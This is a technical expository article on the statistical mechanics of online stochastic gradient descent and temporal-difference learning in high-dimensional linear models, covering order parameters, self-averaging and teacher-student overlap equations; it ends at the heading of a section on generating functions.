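# Statistical mechanics of online learning in high-dimensional linear models

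## Linear models, gradient steps and temporal-difference learning

The statistical mechanics of online learning uses methods from the physics of large collections of particles to calculate how a learning program's error falls as it trains on random examples. The simplest case is the linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each of many input quantities (the features) by an adjustable weight and adding up the products. After each batch of examples, a training rule changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

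Because the examples are random, the weight changes are too, so two runs that start from the same weights and see different examples finish with different weights. Yet their error curves are often nearly identical, and the match improves as the number of weights grows. Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, showed this in simulations of the perceptron, a linear model that outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. They tracked the overlap between the learned weights and those of a "teacher" perceptron that supplied the right answers, and its fluctuations shrank as the system grew. This raises the question of how thousands of randomly changing weights produce one repeatable curve. It should also be possible to compute such a regular curve without a simulation.

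### The model and its loss

A fixed function, the feature map, turns an input $x$ (an image, say) into a list of $N$ numbers $\psi(x) = (\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N)$. The model's prediction is

$$f(x) = \frac{w\cdot\psi(x)}{\sqrt N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\psi_i(x).$$

The feature map can be arbitrarily nonlinear; the model is linear because training changes only $w$. One experiment in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) used 4,000 features, each a random combination of the pixels of a handwritten digit, with negative results set to zero. Networks whose features change during training need a different theory.

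The factor $\sqrt N$ keeps the numbers sensible. If weights and features are of order one and their signs are haphazard, a sum of $N$ products has a typical size of $\sqrt N$, and the division brings the prediction back to order one whatever the size of the model. (Bordelon and Pehlevan leave the factor out, which amounts to measuring the weights in different units.)

The covariance matrix $\Sigma = \langle\psi\psi^\top\rangle$ describes how the features vary together, where the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. Strictly, this is the matrix of second moments, which equals the covariance when the features have mean zero. Its eigenvectors $u_k$ are directions in feature space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the mean squared component of $\psi$ along $u_k$. Features are "isotropic" when all the eigenvalues are equal. Features of real images are far from isotropic, because a few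 directions carry most of the variance.

Suppose now that some target weights $w^*$ give the right answer, $y = w^*\cdot\psi/\sqrt N$, and write $e_n = w^* - w_n$ for the weight error after $n$ steps. The squared loss on one example is $(y-f)^2$. The test loss is its average over inputs that the model has never seen:

$$L_n = \Big\langle \Big(\frac{e_n\cdot\psi}{\sqrt N}\Big)^2\Big\rangle = \frac1N\, e_n^\top\Sigma\, e_n = \frac1N\sum_k \lambda_k\,(u_k\cdot e_n)^2 .$$

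A large weight error along a direction of tiny variance therefore adds almost nothing to $L_n$. If part of the target cannot be written as a linear combination of the features, the mean square of that part adds a constant to $L_n$ that training cannot reduce.

### One gradient step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws $B$ fresh examples, computes how the loss on them changes with each weight, and moves the weights downhill. On example $\mu$ the residual, the gap between the right answer and the prediction, is $\Delta^\mu = e_n\cdot\psi^\mu/\sqrt N$. Half the squared loss has the gradient $-\Delta^\mu\psi^\mu/\sqrt N$ with respect to $w$. Averaging over the batch and taking a step of size $\eta N$ against the gradient gives, in terms of the weight error,

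$$e_{n+1} = e_n - \frac{\eta\sqrt N}{B}\sum_{\mu=1}^B \Delta^\mu\,\psi^\mu .$$

The $\sqrt N$ in the prediction shrinks the gradient, and the extra $N$ in the step size undoes this. When we substitute the definition of $\Delta^\mu$, the factors of $\sqrt N$ cancel and the change becomes $-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_\mu \psi^\mu(\psi^\mu\cdot e_n)$. The examples are new, so they are independent of $e_n$, and the average of each $\psi^\mu\psi^{\mu\top}$ is $\Sigma$. The average change is therefore $-\eta\Sigma e_n$.

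On average, each step multiplies the error along $u_k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k$. With an infinite batch, this would hold exactly, and the loss after $n$ steps would be $\frac1N\sum_k\lambda_k(u_k\cdot e_0)^2(1-\eta\lambda_k)^{2n}$. The error would shrink first along high-variance directions and much later along low-variance ones.

A finite batch adds noise to the weight updates. The random part of the change in weight $i$ is a sum of $B$ terms, and for large $N$ its standard deviation is about $\eta\sqrt{L_n\Sigma_{ii}/\alpha}$, where $\alpha = B/N$ is the number of fresh examples per feature. For a given $\alpha$, the noise in each weight is as large in a model with a million features as in one with a thousand. For example, take isotropic features with $\Sigma_{ii}=1$, and let $\eta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $L_n = 1$. A weight with error 0.5 moves 0.05 towards its target on average, but the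 noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the weight moves away from its target in about three steps out of ten.

### Policy evaluation and the TD(0) update

Temporal-difference (TD) learning applies nearly the same step to a harder kind of target. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through a series of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and collects a reward $R(s)$ in each. In policy evaluation the agent's rule for choosing actions, its policy, stays fixed, and the task is only to predict how much reward lies ahead. The value function makes this precise:

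$$V(s_0) = \Big\langle \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big\rangle = R(s_0) + \gamma\,\langle V(s_1)\rangle .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second equality holds because everything after the first reward is the value of the next state, discounted once.

One could wait for an episode to end, add up the discounted rewards and use the total as an ordinary regression target. TD learning doesn't wait. It uses the second form of the equation and lets the linear estimate $\hat V(s) = w\cdot\psi(s)/\sqrt N$ stand in for the unknown value of the next state. The TD error is

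$$\Delta(t) = R(s_t) + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the present one. In the version that Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, analyse, each step draws $B$ independent episodes of $T$ states and sets

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + \frac{\eta\sqrt N}{TB}\sum_{\mu=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta^\mu(t)\,\psi(s^\mu_t).$$

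This is TD(0), the simplest temporal-difference method, whose target depends on no state beyond the next one. When $\gamma = 0$, it reduces to the gradient step above, with the reward as the target.

A three-state example shows how it works. From state 1, the agent goes to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. State 2 always leads to state 3, and the episode ends after state 3. Only state 3 gives a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Working backwards, we get the true values $V(3) = 1$, $V(2) = 0.9$ and $V(1) = 0.9\times(0.9+1)/2 = 0.855$.

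In this example, the model has four features, so $\sqrt N = 2$, and neighbouring states overlap somewhat. The current weights are $w = (0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8)$.

| State | Features | True value | Estimate before | Estimate after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.855 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.635 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and receives no reward. The TD error is $0 + 0.9\times0.6 - 0.4 = 0.14$. With $\eta = 0.25$ and this single transition as the batch, the weights change by $0.25\times2\times0.14 = 0.07$ times the features of state 1, and become $(0.47, 0.47, 0.8, 0.8)$. The estimate for state 1 rises by 0.07. The estimate for state 2 also rises, because the two states share a feature. This raises the target for state 1 from 0.54 to 0.5715, almost half as much as the estimate for state 1 rose.

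### Why the update is only half a gradient

The target contains the model's own prediction, a practice called bootstrapping. The TD error therefore depends on the weights through both $\hat V(s_t)$ and $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. The true gradient of the squared TD error includes the derivatives of both. TD(0) differentiates only $\hat V(s_t)$ and treats the target as a constant, so it is called a "semi-gradient" method.

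In the example, the full gradient step would have changed the weights by $(0.07, 0.007, -0.063, 0)$. This closes the gap faster, but partly by lowering the estimate for state 2 from 0.6 to 0.572, even though its true value is 0.9 and the transition gave no information about what follows state 2.

A better reason for leaving out the second term is that it would move correct estimates away from the true values. When the estimates are exactly right, the TD error from state 1 is $0.9\times0.9 - 0.855 = -0.045$ if the agent goes to state 2, and $0.9\times1 - 0.855 = +0.045$ if it goes to state 3. The semi-gradient updates cancel on average, so the true values are a fixed point of the average update. The full gradient would also raise the estimate for state 2 after every negative error and lower the estimate for state 3 after every positive error, pulling the two together.

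In ordinary regression with a learnable, noise-free target, the residuals vanish when the weights are right, and so does the sampling noise. Here the TD errors are still $\pm0.045$ when every prediction is perfect, so the weights keep fluctuating if the step size is constant. Bordelon and colleagues found that TD learning curves plateau for this kind of reason.

Let $e_n$ now be the difference between the current weights and the weights at which the update, averaged over episodes, vanishes. Its average change per step is $-\eta A e_n$, with $A = \bar\Sigma - \gamma\bar\Sigma_+$, where $\bar\Sigma$ averages $\psi(s_t)\psi(s_t)^\top$ along the episode and $\bar\Sigma_+$ averages $\psi(s_t)\psi(s_{t+1})^\top$. Because the order of the states matters, $\bar\Sigma_+$ is generally not symmetric, and neither is $A$. The gradient of a quadratic loss always involves a symmetric matrix, so the average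 TD(0) update is generally not a gradient step on any quadratic loss. Much of the older theory models only this average change, using a differential equation. *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise* (2026) adds a random term to this equation to track how the weights spread out.

### Fresh examples and reused ones

In online learning, each step uses new examples and then discards them. Collins-Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, call this one-pass or streaming SGD. Multi-pass learning reuses a training set of $P$ examples, drawing them at random with replacement, cycling through them in a fixed order, or reshuffling them before each pass. Mace and Coolen use "on-line" differently, for any rule that updates after a single example, even when the examples come from a fixed set.

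The distinction matters because the derivation above relied on new examples being independent of $e_n$ when it replaced $\psi\psi^\top$ by $\Sigma$. When an example is reused, the weights already depend on it, so its residual tends to be smaller than that of a fresh example, and the average step is no longer $-\eta\Sigma e_n$. As *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets* explains, both the training set and the order of the draws are random, and a theory has to show that neither affects the curve in a large system.

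According to Mace and Coolen, the effect of reusing data depends on the ratio $\delta = P/N$. If the ratio grows without limit, reuse makes no difference. If it stays finite, they write, one needs "much more powerful mathematical tools". In simulations with 2,000 features, Collins-Woodfin and Paquette found that several passes over a small training set gave a much lower error than a single pass, while for large sets the two were close and the multi-pass run did slightly worse. In *SGD in the Large*, Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021) simulated multi-pass training on 1,000 examples, and a streaming model of the same problem differed visibly from it at every step size they tried. The online theory is easier, but applying it to reused data without checking would be a mistake.

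### Typical curves and guaranteed bounds

Most theory of learning algorithms consists of worst-case bounds, which limit the error for any data in a given class. Statistical mechanics is used to calculate the error itself in the average case, for data drawn from a stated distribution. Paquette and colleagues compare this choice to the one in analyzing QuickSort, a sorting algorithm that is slow on a few inputs and fast on nearly all others. A worst-case analysis of QuickSort is correct but gives a poor idea of how long a sort will take.

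Their rates show that the worst-case bound can be much looser than the average-case error. Let $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the training set's covariance, and let $t$ count passes through the data. The standard worst-case bound on the excess error behaves like $\exp(-\eta\lambda_- t + \tfrac12\eta^2\lambda_+^2 t)$. For isotropic Gaussian features and moderate step sizes, the average-case error behaves like $t^{-3/2}\exp(-2\eta\lambda_- t)$. With four examples per feature, the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25. At $\eta = 0.05$, the exponents are $-0.006t$ for the bound and $-0.025t$ for the average-case error, which differ by a factor of four. At $\eta = 0.2$, the bound grows with time and so is uninformative, while the average-case error still falls as $t^{-3/2}e^{-0.1t}$.

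Bounds can misrepresent the shape of a learning curve as well as its rate of improvement. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, recalls that early worst-case theory described smooth improvement with more data in models where exact calculations later showed sudden jumps to perfect performance.

Paquette and colleagues' sharper answer depends on a proof that requires data matrices with no preferred directions. Real data sets do have preferred directions, but the formula also matched simulations that violated this assumption. Guarantees apply more broadly. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, prove that with suitably shrinking step sizes, the TD value estimates converge for nearly any bounded features, even when some duplicate others. Their theorem does not predict what the error will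 be after, say, a thousand steps. Li and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive guarantees for constant step sizes in high dimensions.

### What "large system" means

To take the large-system limit (also called the thermodynamic limit), statistical physicists study a sequence of ever larger models. They let $N$ grow while keeping ratios such as $B/N$ or $P/N$ fixed, and find which quantities approach definite values. They then use those values to approximate a real model of finite size.

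For example, if the $N$ features are independent standard Gaussians, the squared length of the feature vector divided by $N$, $|\psi|^2/N$, has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 0.45 for ten features, 0.045 for a thousand and 0.0045 for a hundred thousand. Each individual feature is equally random at every $N$. Mace and Coolen compare the weights to the molecules in a bucket of water, whose individual positions are of no interest.

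The test loss is also an average over $N$ directions, which is why it can settle while the weights keep jumping. This requires proof, because an average settles only if its terms aren't too strongly dependent, and the weights share the same $B$ residuals at every step. *Self-averaging and On-line Learning* (Reents and Urbanczik, 1998) gave general conditions under which a few such averages, which physicists call order parameters, follow a deterministic path. For least squares with one example per step, Collins-Woodfin and Paquette proved that the loss of a single run stays close to a deterministic curve, with a gap that shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt N$ when the number of steps is proportional to $N$.

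The limit also simplifies the calculations. A prediction is a sum of many small terms, so the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian. An average over $N$-dimensional inputs then reduces to an average over two Gaussian variables, as *On-line learning through simple perceptron with a margin* points out.

Classical statistics instead fixes the number of features and lets the number of steps grow. For TD learning in that regime, *Improved Berry-Esseen bounds for multivariate nonlinear statistics in convex distance* (2026) restates the standard result that the error of the time-averaged weights, multiplied by the square root of the number of steps, approaches a normal distribution. As the steps increase, each weight gets more and more examples, and the noise in the weights averages out. In the proportional limit with a fixed number of steps, the number of examples per weight stays finite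 however large the model becomes, so the noise in the weights persists and adds a definite amount to the loss.

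## Order parameters and when their equations close

When the features are independent standard Gaussians, we can use a few lines of averaging to calculate exactly how much this noise adds. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is then the identity and the test loss is $L_n = |e_n|^2/N$, so we only need to track the squared length of the weight error.

### The isotropic Gaussian recursion

Write $S = \frac1B\sum_\mu \psi^\mu\psi^{\mu\top}$ for the covariance matrix of one batch. The gradient step becomes $e_{n+1} = (I-\eta S)\,e_n$, and therefore

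$$|e_{n+1}|^2 = |e_n|^2 - 2\eta\, e_n^\top S e_n + \eta^2\, e_n^\top S^2 e_n .$$

Now average over the batch while holding $e_n$ fixed, which we may do because the examples are new. The average of $S$ is the identity, so the middle term gives $-2\eta|e_n|^2$. The last term is a sum over pairs of examples:

$$e_n^\top S^2 e_n = \frac1{B^2}\sum_{\mu,\nu}(e_n\cdot\psi^\mu)(\psi^\mu\cdot\psi^\nu)(\psi^\nu\cdot e_n).$$

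Each of the $B(B-1)$ pairs of different examples contributes $|e_n|^2$ on average. The other $B$ terms pair an example with itself and equal $(e_n\cdot\psi)^2|\psi|^2$. To average this, split $|\psi|^2$ into the squared component along $e_n$ and the $N-1$ squared components perpendicular to it. The component along $e_n$ contributes 3, the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian, and the others contribute 1 each, so the average is $(N+2)|e_n|^2$. (Non-Gaussian features have other fourth moments, which change this count.) Adding everything up gives

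$$\langle|e_{n+1}|^2\rangle = \Big[(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{N+1}{B}\Big]\,|e_n|^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \Big[(1-\eta)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{\alpha}\Big]\,|e_n|^2 ,$$

where the arrow is the limit of large $N$ at fixed $\alpha = B/N$. Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the factor for any batch size, extending a calculation that Werfel and colleagues made in 2004 for one example per step. An infinite batch would leave only $(1-\eta)^2$. The noise term $\eta^2/\alpha$ comes from the examples paired with themselves, and it survives in a large model because each feature vector has a squared length of about $N$.

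When $\alpha = 0.1$, there is one fresh example for every ten features, and the factor is $1-2\eta+11\eta^2$. It is below 1 only when $\eta$ is below $2/11$, and it reaches its minimum of $10/11$ at $\eta = 1/11$.

| Step size $\eta$ | Loss factor per step, infinite batch | Loss factor per step, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.928 |
| 1/11 | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| 0.15 | 0.723 | 0.948 |
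| 2/11 | 0.669 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.563 | 1.188 |

With an infinite batch, any step size below 2 would converge, and $\eta=1$ would reach the target in one step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best constant step size halves the loss about every seven steps. For general $\alpha$, the best step size is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and each step multiplies the loss by $1/(1+\alpha)$. An infinite batch with the same step size would multiply the loss by the square of this factor, so the noise exactly doubles the number of steps needed.

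Smaller batches reduce the loss further here for the same number of examples. Suppose we have $N$ examples and always choose the best step size. One batch of $N$ reduces the loss to 0.5 of its starting value, ten batches of $N/10$ to 0.386, and $N$ single examples to about 0.368. Bordelon and Pehlevan proved that single examples are optimal for isotropic features when the total number of examples is fixed. Large batches can finish sooner on parallel hardware, however.

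### Closure, self-averaging and order parameters

The right-hand side of the recursion depends on the weights only through $|e_n|^2$. Two models with the same $|e_n|$ therefore have the same expected loss at every later step, even if one has all its error in a single weight and the other has it spread evenly over a million. The direction of $e_n$ cannot matter because isotropic Gaussian features have the same distribution in every direction.

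A set of functions of the weights, $\Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_k$, with $k$ fixed as $N$ grows, is closed if, for large $N$, the average change of each function in the next step depends on the weights only through the current values of $\Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_k$. (Some theories use a weaker form, in which the change also depends on past values.) *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) makes this condition precise. It requires the average change, computed from the full weight vector, to approach some function $h(\Omega)$ as $N$ grows, uniformly over all weight vectors whose $\Omega$ values lie in a bounded region. The covariance of the random part of the change must also approach a function of $\Omega$.

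Closure concerns the average next step and leaves open how much individual runs differ. A quantity is self-averaging if its variance over runs, divided by its squared mean, goes to zero as $N$ grows, so that a single run gives the average value. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) describes this as concentration around the mean. Averages over many weights are often self-averaging, but quantities that grow exponentially with $N$ usually are not, because a tiny relative change in the exponent changes them enormously. *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* gives the standard example, the partition function, which is a sum of exponentials of the energy and does not generally self-average even where the energy does.

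An order parameter is an average over many weights or examples that self-averages and belongs to a set of quantities whose equations close. Ben Arous and colleagues use the broader term "summary statistic" for any function of the weights that one chooses to track, and many summary statistics are not order parameters.

The largest single weight does not have a closed equation, because its present value does not determine its next value. Suppose that it equals 3 in each of two models, that no other weight comes close, and that $\eta = 0.1$ with a batch so large that the noise is negligible. If the target for this weight is 3 in the first model and 0 in the second, the weight stays at 3 in the first and falls to 2.7 in the second. Tracking $|e|^2/N$ as well does not help, because we can adjust the remaining weights until $|e|^2/N$ is the same in both models.

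A single weight, such as the first, fails as an order parameter for a different reason. It stays random however large the model is, even though the equations for its error and $|e|^2/N$ close together. The error changes by $-\eta$ times itself on average, plus noise whose variance depends only on $|e|^2/N$.

In *Dynamics of Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, Coolen and Saad test separately whether a set of averages is deterministic and whether its equations close. They derive an equation for the probability distribution of any such set, with a drift term for the mean change and a diffusion term for the spread. The averages are deterministic if the diffusion term vanishes as $N$ grows, and their equations close if the drift term does not depend explicitly on time, except through externally set quantities such as a changing learning rate. The proof in *Universality of high-dimensional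 scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) likewise shows that the limiting average change depends only on the summary statistics, and then that the random part is identically zero.

The equations can close even when the loss does not self-average. Rae, Heimel and Coolen (2000), in *Non-Deterministic Learning Dynamics in Large Neural Networks due to Structural Data Bias*, studied perceptrons whose inputs have a bias that does not shrink as $N$ grows. They derived exact closed laws that agreed with their simulations. These laws are random, so the error varies from run to run even in an infinitely large network.

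Reents and Urbanczik constructed an even simpler case. A student perceptron starts with all its weights at zero. Half of its inputs are Gaussian, and the other half are a small multiple of the teacher's weight vector. If the first input is this multiple, the student copies it and makes no more mistakes. If the first input is Gaussian, the student follows the usual slow learning curve, so the average of the two curves doesn't describe either kind of run.

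Their conditions for self-averaging rule this out. The drift must not change abruptly near the predicted curve, but here it does at zero weights. The average change in the order parameters must approach that drift as $N$ grows, and the mean squared change must not grow faster than the square of the order parameters. If these conditions hold and the starting values and the drift are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt N$, the variance around the curve is at most of order $1/N$ at any fixed time. The linear model with isotropic Gaussian features satisfies all three conditions, since its drift is proportional to $|e|^2$.

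Without the limit on growth, nearly every run can still follow the predicted curve while the average over runs does not. In another of Reents and Urbanczik's examples, a rare large first step sets off explosive growth, and the few runs where this happens make the average diverge.

### One example at a time

Much of the literature updates the weights after every example. Put $B=1$ in the recursion. The step size must now shrink with $N$, because otherwise the noise term $\eta^2(N+1)$ would blow up, so set $\eta = \eta_0/N$ with $\eta_0$ fixed. The factor becomes

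$$1 - \frac{2\eta_0-\eta_0^2}{N} + \frac{2\eta_0^2}{N^2}.$$

One example changes the loss by a fraction of order $1/N$, so a noticeable change takes a number of steps proportional to $N$. We therefore measure time as $t = n/N$, the number of examples seen per feature. With $C = |e|^2/N$, the limit of large $N$ is

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -(2\eta_0-\eta_0^2)\,C, \qquad C(t) = C(0)\,e^{-(2\eta_0-\eta_0^2)t}.$$

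This rate has a simple geometric explanation. The feature vector $\psi$ has a squared length close to $N$, so the update removes a fraction $\eta_0$ of the error's component along $\psi$ and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. The square of the component along $\psi$ is multiplied by $(1-\eta_0)^2$, so it loses a fraction $2\eta_0-\eta_0^2$ of its value. On average, this square makes up $1/N$ of $|e|^2$. At $\eta_0=1$ the update removes the component entirely, so this step size is the best. At $\eta_0=2$ it reverses the component's sign without changing its size, and beyond 2 the error grows. Sollich and Barber's *Online learning from finite training sets* gives the same critical value when the training set is large and there is no weight decay.

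This picture also shows how quickly self-averaging sets in as $N$ grows. At $\eta_0=1$ each example multiplies $|e|^2$ by about $1-z^2/N$, where $z$ is a fresh standard Gaussian. The logarithm of $C$ is therefore a sum of independent terms, and its mean falls by $t$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2t/N}$. After one example per feature, separate runs differ by about 2% for 5,000 features and 0.2% for 500,000.

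Gradient flow moves the weights continuously downhill on the test loss, with no sampling noise. It would give

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -2\eta_0\,C,$$

without the $\eta_0^2$ term. At $\eta_0 = 0.1$ the two rates are 0.19 and 0.2, a negligible difference for most purposes. At $\eta_0=1$, after three examples per feature, gradient flow predicts a loss of 0.25% of the initial value, when the true figure is 5%. At $\eta_0=2$ it predicts rapid learning and there is none.

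The extra term is the squared length of the update. To first order, an example with residual $\Delta$ reduces $|e|^2$ by $2\eta_0\Delta^2$. The update also moves each weight by roughly $\eta_0\Delta/\sqrt N$ in a direction that is mostly noise. The squares of these $N$ changes add up to $\eta_0^2\Delta^2$, which is of the same order as the reduction. In a model with a fixed number of weights, small steps make this second-order term negligible. Here the change in each weight goes to zero as $N$ grows, but the number of weights grows fast enough to keep the sum of squares from vanishing.

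Ben Arous and colleagues call this term the "population corrector". They show that it can appear at only one scaling of the step size with $N$, which they call critical. If the step size shrinks any faster, the correction vanishes and gradient flow becomes accurate. But the number of examples must then grow like $1/\eta_0$ for the model to learn anything, as *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) points out. Coolen and Saad isolate the same effect by comparing updates on single examples with updates of the same nominal size that average over the whole training set. The averaging cancels most of the sideways motion, and their equations for the two methods differ only in the terms quadratic in the learning rate.

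With noisy answers, the term also sets a floor on the loss. If the labels carry independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared residual is $C+\sigma^2$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -2\eta_0 C + \eta_0^2\,(C+\sigma^2).$$

For $\eta_0$ below 2, $C$ settles at $\eta_0\sigma^2/(2-\eta_0)$, which agrees with Sollich and Barber's result for very large training sets. The remaining error is as large as the label noise at $\eta_0=1$ and about a twentieth of it at $\eta_0=0.1$. Gradient flow would reduce this error to zero.

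### Student and teacher overlaps

Physicists developed this kind of calculation in the 1990s, mostly for nonlinear networks. Reents and Urbanczik credit Amari (1967) and Kinzel and Ruján (1990) with introducing online learning. In the first half of the decade, Biehl and Schwarze, and then Saad and Solla, extended the approach from perceptrons to networks with hidden units. In all of this work, the order parameters are overlaps among the weight vectors of a teacher network and the student network that learns from it.

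For a perceptron there are two: $R = w\cdot w^*/N$, which measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and $Q = |w|^2/N$, the student's squared length. If the teacher has $|w^*|^2=N$ and the student changes its weights only after a mistake, Reents and Urbanczik's version of the equations is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \eta_0\,\frac{1-R/\sqrt Q}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = 2\eta_0\,\frac{R-\sqrt Q}{\sqrt{2\pi}} + \frac{\eta_0^2}{\pi}\arccos\frac{R}{\sqrt Q}.$$

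The arccosine divided by $\pi$ is the probability that student and teacher disagree on a random input. It multiplies $\eta_0^2$ because the student takes a step only when they disagree.

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, treat a student with $K$ hidden units and a teacher with $M$. In the notation used here, student unit $i$ receives $x_i = w_i\cdot\psi/\sqrt N$, teacher unit $m$ receives $y_m = w^*_m\cdot\psi/\sqrt N$, and each network adds up the values of an S-shaped function $g$ of these inputs. The order parameters are

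$$Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{N}, \qquad R_{im} = \frac{w_i\cdot w^*_m}{N},$$

and the teacher's own overlaps $T_{ml} = w^*_m\cdot w^*_l/N$ stay fixed. Let $\delta_i = g'(x_i)\big[\sum_m g(y_m) - \sum_j g(x_j)\big]$, the error on the current example multiplied by the slope of unit $i$. Then

$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt} = \eta_0\langle\delta_i\,y_m\rangle, \qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt} = \eta_0\langle\delta_i\,x_k\rangle + \eta_0\langle\delta_k\,x_i\rangle + \eta_0^2\langle\delta_i\,\delta_k\rangle .$$

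These equations close because the input enters the averages only through the $K+M$ numbers $x_i$ and $y_m$. For a new Gaussian input, these numbers are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances $Q$, $R$ and $T$, so every average on the right-hand side is a function of these overlaps. *Align, then memorise* (2020) notes that the averages can be worked out explicitly for linear networks and when $g$ is the error function, as Saad and Solla chose.

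The linear model of the previous pages is the case $K=M=1$ with $g(x)=x$. Then $\delta = y-x$, and the equations reduce to

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \eta_0(T-R), \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = 2\eta_0(R-Q) + \eta_0^2\,(T-2R+Q).$$

Since $C = |w^*-w|^2/N = T-2R+Q$, combining the equations for $R$ and $Q$ again gives $dC/dt = -(2\eta_0-\eta_0^2)C$. The nonlinear equations don't reduce to a single equation, and they have richer solutions.

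With three hidden units in each network, for example, there are nine overlaps between student and teacher and six within the student. Saad and Solla integrated the equations at $\eta_0=0.1$. At first, all three student units came to resemble all three teacher units equally, and the error stayed on a long plateau. Then each student unit began to specialise in one teacher unit, and the error fell towards zero. Dropping the $\eta_0^2$ term gives a plateau at an error of 0.0203 whatever the learning rate. In the full equations, the plateau error is higher and increases with the learning rate, because the noisy updates push the student's weights in directions orthogonal to every teacher unit's weights. The full equations also give a maximum learning rate, about $\sqrt3\,\pi/K$ for large $K$, above which the student cannot reach the perfect solution. Gradient flow has no such maximum, for the same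 reason as in the linear case.

These derivations assumed self-averaging without proving it. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved it in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* for the case where both layers of the student learn. Up to any fixed time, the expected distance between the actual overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$. A single run with 784 inputs agreed very well with the predicted error curve. Their theorem assumes that $g$ is bounded, which excludes the linear student, but the conditions of Reents and Urbanczik cover it.

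### Coolen and Saad's four conditions

Coolen and Saad later listed four assumptions behind this work and called them "vital conditions, without which the standard method fails". Each supports a different step of the argument.

A teacher generates the examples, and its weight vectors determine which averages to track, namely the overlaps. In the linear model, the teacher's weights are the target weights $w^*$, which are needed to define the weight error $e$. For less structured problems, Ben Arous and colleagues suggest starting with a quantity of interest, such as the loss, and adding any new quantities that appear in the equations until the set closes. The set may not close after a few additions. For instance, when features have unequal variance, the equation for $|e|^2$ involves a different average, $e^\top\Sigma e$.

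As the number of inputs goes to infinity, the fluctuations of the overlaps vanish, and the central limit theorem can make $x_i$ and $y_m$ Gaussian even when the individual inputs are not. Coolen and Saad considered this limit the least restrictive of the four assumptions, citing earlier work on finite systems. Sollich and Barber's simulations of a linear student support this view, since they closely matched the infinite-size theory with only 50 weights. The isotropic Gaussian recursion closes exactly at every $N$ and needs the limit only for self-averaging.

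One condition is that the number of hidden units stays finite, which keeps the list of order parameters short. A student with $K$ units has $K(K+1)/2$ overlaps among its own weight vectors. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, that is about half a million overlaps to describe a million weights, which simplifies the description very little. Small fluctuations in so many overlaps could also add up to a large effect. A linear model has one unit, so it always meets this condition. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) relaxes the condition for nonlinear students, using a reduced set of order parameters that remains valid when there are more hidden units than inputs.

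The training set is much larger than the number of updates, so every example is new and independent of the current weights. $x_i$ and $y_m$ are then Gaussian with covariances given by the overlaps, and the equations depend on this to close. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, explain that a very large training set works as well as fresh data because small batches drawn from it rarely include an example the model has already seen. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, recover Saad and Solla's equations from a theory of reused data by letting the number of examples per weight go to infinity. Sollich and Barber found that when this number is finite and training reuses examples, even a linear student needs an infinite hierarchy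 of order parameters.

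## From the update rule to an integral over order parameters

The derivations so far required proposing a list of averages and then checking that their equations closed. When training reuses examples, this approach can lead to an infinite hierarchy of equations, as it did for Sollich and Barber. A method from the field theory of random processes avoids having to guess the averages. It starts from the probability of an entire training run and averages over the examples, which produces the order parameters.

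We apply the method here to isotropic Gaussian features, where each step is already known to multiply the loss by $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2/\alpha$. For this model, the derivation is much longer than the direct calculation. But the same operations also work for correlated states and reused data, where no short calculation is available, and they give the distribution of each weight as well as the loss.

### The generating function

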